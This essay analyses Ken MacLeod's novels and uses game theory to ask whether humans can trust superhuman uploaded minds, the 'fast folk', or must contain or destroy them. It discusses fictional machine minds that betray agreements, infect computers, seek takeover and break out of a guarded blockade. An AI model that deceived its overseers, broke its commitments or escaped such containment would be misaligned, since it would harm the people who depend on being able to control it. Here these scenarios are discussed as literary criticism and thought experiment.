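In *The Cassini Division*, the narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu, mocks the Outwarders' hopes as "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase that became much better known than the novels. The Rapture is the belief, common among American evangelicals, that Christ will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind to suffer. Uploading offers a similar kind of salvation to people who are good with computers.

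MacLeod often gets the credit for "the rapture of the nerds", the best-known joke against the Extropians, but he said in Velcro City Tourist Board's *Science fiction and politics* (2007) that an Extropian coined the phrase "in a self-satirical article". He said his own version was a riff on it, and that he "ripped off" a few other phrases from the article for the same conversation in the novel. He doesn't name the article or its author, and neither has been identified, so the attribution rests on his memory.

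The science fiction writers Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross then took the phrase from him. They used *The Rapture of the Nerds* as the title of a pair of linked novellas (Doctorow and Stross 2006), with a note that they had "nicked" it from MacLeod, and of the novel they made from the novellas in 2012. In their version the clever people have uploaded themselves and gone, and the evangelicals are still in America, digging for tinned food. In an online discussion that September, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a reader quoted a New York Times article crediting MacLeod with the phrase. Stross said that MacLeod had got it from somewhere else, but that he himself couldn't remember where and would ask again. Both writers were milder about the idea than their title suggests. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", and Doctorow found parts of the idea exciting.

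### MacLeod's two suspicions

In a 2007 interview, MacLeod said he had no objection in principle to the Singularity and pointed out that it happens in *The Cassini Division*. But he thought human-equivalent AI was much harder than people supposed, and it had been twenty years away for as long as he could remember. He also suspected that the idea of the Singularity owed its popularity to millenarianism, the recurring belief that some superhuman power is about to transform life on Earth. He thought the Singularity's moment had passed, and placed it "between the fall of the Wall and the fall of the Towers", from 1989 to 2001.

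Even so, MacLeod was not hostile to transhumanism. The World Transhumanist Association, a more academic and politically mixed body than the Extropians, listed him on its letterhead as an honorary supporter. He wasn't active in it, but he wished it well. He would take a life-extending pill if one became available, though he didn't plan to be an early adopter. He also joked that no Extropian changes a light bulb because they are all sitting in the dark waiting for the technology to improve.

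He was still sceptical in early 2026, when the Plutopia News Network's *Ken MacLeod* (2026) listed "skepticism about today's power-hungry 'AI'" among the subjects of a new interview. But his first suspicion has aged badly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been growing fast. This progress has come from building machine intelligence directly, without copying brains, so it doesn't help the Extropians who hoped to be uploaded.

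The second suspicion is harder to test. It may well explain why the Singularity appealed to so many people in the 1990s, but people can believe something for religious reasons and still be right.

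## Could humans live safely beside the fast folk?

New Mars has a store of dead people, kept as recordings, and a store of fast folk, who can bring the dead back. Reid holds the codes that unlock them, and Wilde wants the codes. According to Winter's dissertation on space opera, *Nostalgia for Infinity* (2015), the court rules for Reid on a technicality in Dee's case, but Wilde uses the hearing as cover to steal the codes.

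In Winter's reading, Reid opposes the revival partly because he despises the Abolitionists and partly because what remains of his socialism makes him want to hold back a technology that dehumanises people. He also worked for the macros and saw what became of them. Reid can be wrong about Dee and still have a point about the revival, which could put a whole planet at risk in a way that freeing one runaway does not.

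The outcome of the theft is less clear. Winter writes of Wilde resurrecting the fast folk and the dead, but also quotes a line that places the revival in a distant future that kept receding, as communism had "in the minds of the Communists". Allbery notes in *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod* (2023) that fast folk are still in storage on New Mars in the sequel, so Wilde can't have removed the danger. Fantasy Literature's *The Cassini Division by Ken MacLeod* is probably right that the earlier book settles the quarrel between the two men but leaves relations between humans and posthumans unresolved.

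### The guard on Jupiter

*The Cassini Division* takes place in the early 2300s. By then, viruses in radio signals from the fast folk on Jupiter have crashed nearly every computer on Earth and, according to the review page *Ken MacLeod*, damaged the minds of people who picked up the signals on receivers. The Solar Union, a socialist society without a state, grew out of the collapse. Its elite force, the Cassini Division, destroys anything that rises out of Jupiter's atmosphere. Because the fast folk can infect any digital computer, the Division uses mechanical ones built at the nanometre scale.

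Ellen May Ngwethu, who is about 200 years old, is one of the Division's leaders. Salon (1999) describes her job as the "dirty work" that nobody else wants. In its summary, the fast folk are now threatening to break out of Jupiter. The fast folk also promise gifts. HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (53)* (2020) points out that the Division is planning to strike first, against beings whose goals it cannot understand.

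Ellen May doubts that destroying the fast folk on Jupiter would wrong anyone, because she thinks a recorded mind is only a simulation of the person, however well it talks, and probably not conscious. But she would want the fast folk gone even if they were conscious. As she sees it, humans can either destroy them now or let them live and then deal with them on the fast folk's terms. Nobody has any experience of such beings, so giving them the benefit of the doubt would be wishful thinking. The review page compares the position of humans with that of the peoples of the Americas when Europeans arrived.

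She also remembers that the Outwarders, the fast folk's ancestors, used to tell her they planned to "turn all the dumb mass into smart-matter", which would include the matter humans live on.

The Solar Union's official philosophy, the True Knowledge, seems to be on her side. In the novel, Korean and Japanese bonded labourers work it out in a camp whose library holds only old books by Marx, Darwin, Nietzsche and a few others. It teaches that nothing matters except what matters to you, and that you are free to do whatever is in your power. You fight other people when your interests conflict with theirs, and work with them against the rest when your interests coincide. Allbery doesn't believe anyone could run a solar system this way, because most people want a government they can ignore. MacLeod meant it as the most tough-minded argument he could find for moderate social democracy, and he took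 much of it from Dora Marsden, a feminist editor who wrote in 1914 that growing means being aggressive.

Mary-Lou Smith, a delegate from the Solar Council, draws the opposite conclusion from the same doctrine. She asks why beings with more power and intelligence than humans should be worse, when it would be more reasonable to expect them to be better. Ellen May can only answer, "Because good means good for us!" Smith asks who "us" is. She says that all minds live in a mindless universe and should work together if they can. In her view, "It's the possibility of working together that forges an *us*", and others are a "them" only if working together is impossible.

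By Smith's test, it hardly matters whether the fast folk feel anything. What matters is whether they can keep a bargain.

### Bandits with a short future

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2015) gives a simple model of bargains between selfish parties in *The free development of each is the condition of the war*. Two bandits, Alice and Babur, rob caravans. If they work together, each takes $1,000. If they turn on each other, neither gets anything. If only one turns, the traitor gets $2,000 and the victim loses $500.

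In a single raid, each bandit does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But suppose they expect to keep raiding together, and each will cooperate only until the first betrayal. Let *d* be the value to Babur of the next raid relative to this one, which is below 1 if he is impatient or might not be around for it. Loyalty is worth 1,000 + 1,000*d* + 1,000*d*² + …, or 1,000/(1−*d*). Betrayal is worth 2,000 now and nothing afterwards. Babur therefore does at least as well by staying loyal only if 1,000/(1−*d*) is at least 2,000, which means *d* must be at least one half.

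Henry Farrell, writing in Washington Monthly, argues that the fast folk fail this kind of test because they die or evolve into new beings so quickly that later retaliation means little to them. At a thousand times human speed, a week of human deliberation would last about nineteen years. If a fast mind has, to invent a figure, a 60 per cent chance of vanishing or turning into something else before humans can respond, then *d* is at most 0.4, even if the mind is perfectly patient. At that value, loyalty is worth about 1,667 and betrayal 2,000, so the mind betrays.

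The more someone would lose if betrayed, the surer they need to be before trusting. If Alice could stay at home and get nothing, a single raid would be worth the risk as long as Babur had better than a one-in-three chance of being honest. If betrayal meant enslavement, represented by a loss of $1 million (also an invented figure) instead of $500, she would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure of him. Ellen May could therefore be far too pessimistic about the fast folk and still be right not to trust them.

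Results like these depend heavily on how the game works, as Neel Krishnaswami objected in a comment under Shalizi's essay. If both bandits know which raid is the last, betrayal pays in that raid, so it also pays in the one before, and so on back to the first. If they can sign binding agreements, the dilemma disappears. Krishnaswami thinks small changes to the game can support almost any conclusion. He is right that the arithmetic doesn't prove much about Jupiter, but Farrell needs only the weaker point that partners who won't be around later have less to lose by cheating.

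Humans could try to respond faster, for instance with automatic retaliation at machine speed. This would be awkward for the Division, because the obvious equipment to use is the kind that the fast folk infect. New generations of fast folk might also honour the agreements of earlier ones, as governments keep treaties their predecessors signed, but only if they still benefit from a good reputation.

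### A promise that nobody can enforce

Even patient, long-lived fast folk would have trouble making a believable promise. If they break out of Jupiter, they will become vastly more powerful, and nobody will be able to hold them to it. Farrell notes that this closely resembles one of the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why rational opponents go to war.

Suppose humans and the fast folk have 100 units of resources to divide, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the winner with 80. These numbers are invented.

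| | Before the breakout | After the breakout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans' chance of winning a war | 80% | 10% |
| What humans can expect from war | 64 | 8 |
| What the fast folk can expect from war | 16 | 72 |

Before the breakout, a split of 70 for the humans and 30 for the fast folk would suit both sides better than war. After it, the fast folk can expect 72 from fighting, so they have no selfish reason to settle for 30, and the humans can hope to keep 28 at most. If the humans foresee this, they will attack before the breakout, when they can expect 64 from fighting, even if the fast folk are sincere in offering them 70.

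This framing suggests an option that Ellen May leaves out. The danger comes from the change in power, so humans could bargain more safely if they prevented that change by keeping the fast folk on Jupiter under guard. The blockade has worked so far, but the fast folk spent centuries of that time in something like a dream. Guarding Jupiter also wouldn't stop somebody on New Mars from reviving the minds stored there.

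### Who has the better of the argument?

Shalizi thinks Ellen May has "very much the worse of her argument" with Smith. Under the True Knowledge, people should ally with whoever has the most power and the most similar interests. Turning down such an ally is stupid because it leaves you weaker than you need to be, though it isn't wicked, since the doctrine has no concept of wickedness. Shalizi sees no reason to apply this to humans but not to posthumans. He allows an exception if Ellen May can destroy the fast folk, because that would leave no power to join or fear.

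That is a large exception, because in this novel she can. Shalizi's own summary of the research also makes Smith's position harder to defend. He writes that cooperation evolves only to the extent that each party has "enough power to make the other *hurt* if betrayed". Humans have that power over the fast folk on Jupiter but would lose it after a breakout, so even if Smith's "us" exists now, it could soon be gone.

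The novel mentions a way for the weak to be safe without being able to hurt anyone. Babies and many animals have power over human adults because evolution has made adults care about them. A reader named Matt, commenting on Shalizi's essay, called this a cop-out in a future where people can rewire their own brains, since they could also change whom they care about. The objection is even stronger for the fast folk, whose minds change so quickly that humans could not count on any fondness for them lasting.

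### Treachery and rights

The fast folk cheat as soon as they can and try to absorb everyone within reach, and the Division destroys them. Ellen May is proved right, but only because MacLeod wrote it that way. His friend Iain M. Banks filled the Culture novels with machine Minds that are benevolent and far more capable than people. Another of Shalizi's readers, Luke, pointed out that the fast folk had been slave-drivers and mass murderers from the start, so their treachery is weak evidence about powerful minds in general, even within the story.

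Farrell's reasoning is better evidence than the plot because it would apply even to fast folk with a much nicer history. But it describes incentives, and people sometimes act against theirs. Farrell himself notices that the Division has the weapons to dominate the Union and does not use them that way. A reader commenting under MacLeod's replies to his critics recalled that Reid makes a related point at the end of the novel, when he asks "What are socialists for?" and says the Union would have been better off letting the fast folk run wild on the New Mars side of the wormhole.

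Even if the fast folk were as dangerous as Ellen May believes, they might still have rights. People can kill an attacker in self-defence without denying that the attacker is a person, but they have to show that nothing milder would have worked and that they killed the ones who were threatening them. This is hard to show for a whole planet of minds. Allbery praises MacLeod for seeing that posthumans need not all want the same thing, and if they don't, an attack on Jupiter also kills those who would have kept the peace. Leaving the fast folk switched off on New Mars is less drastic because somebody can still revive them later, though the dead who depend on them have to wait too.

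The critic Farah Mendlesohn, whose essay Winter discusses, accuses the novel of setting up a false opposition between the fast folk and the Solar Union in a way that excuses and even glamorises genocide. Winter replies that the fast folk represent global capitalism, which MacLeod has good reason to treat as a threat to socialism. That may be part of what they represent, but it answers Mendlesohn only if readers, like Ellen May, stop thinking of the fast folk as minds. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, could not decide whether Ellen May was the saviour of the human race, its biggest mass murderer or both.

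### One machine against its rivals

Ellen May might be fighting for an artificial intelligence without knowing it. In its 2000 interview with MacLeod, Reason suggested that, judging by *The Sky Road*, an artificial intelligence guides the Solar Union too. The choice at the end of *The Cassini Division* would then be between two societies directed by machines. MacLeod said that few people had spotted this, and that the irony of the book is that it describes "a war of one artificial intelligence against its rivals".

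If so, billions of humans have been living well beside a powerful machine mind for generations, which counts against Ellen May's view that it can't be done. This is only a little reassuring, though, because people who don't know that a machine is guiding them have no way to judge how safe they are.

In *The Sky Road*, history goes differently and nobody has to decide about the fast folk. In the mid-twenty-first century Myra Godwin, a leader of the small Kazakh republic that sold nuclear deterrence, sets off a cascade of destruction in orbit. It wipes out the armed satellites, which in Winter's account a menacing artificial intelligence has occupied. The debris ends space travel, stranding Reid's movement just as it was about to leave Earth. The communist army that might have founded the Solar Union fails too. MacLeod explained to a reader that its advance "ran into the sand" after the West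 collapsed sooner than the communists expected and the Greens took the cities.

Centuries later, people remember Myra as the Deliverer, who, according to the Kirkus review of *The Sky Road*, averted global war and possible human extinction. A clan called the Tinkers looks after what is left of computing, which most other people fear. Workers in Scotland are building a spaceship again. MacLeod told *Reason* that, of all the societies in his books, his "lazy, selfish preference" would be for this one.
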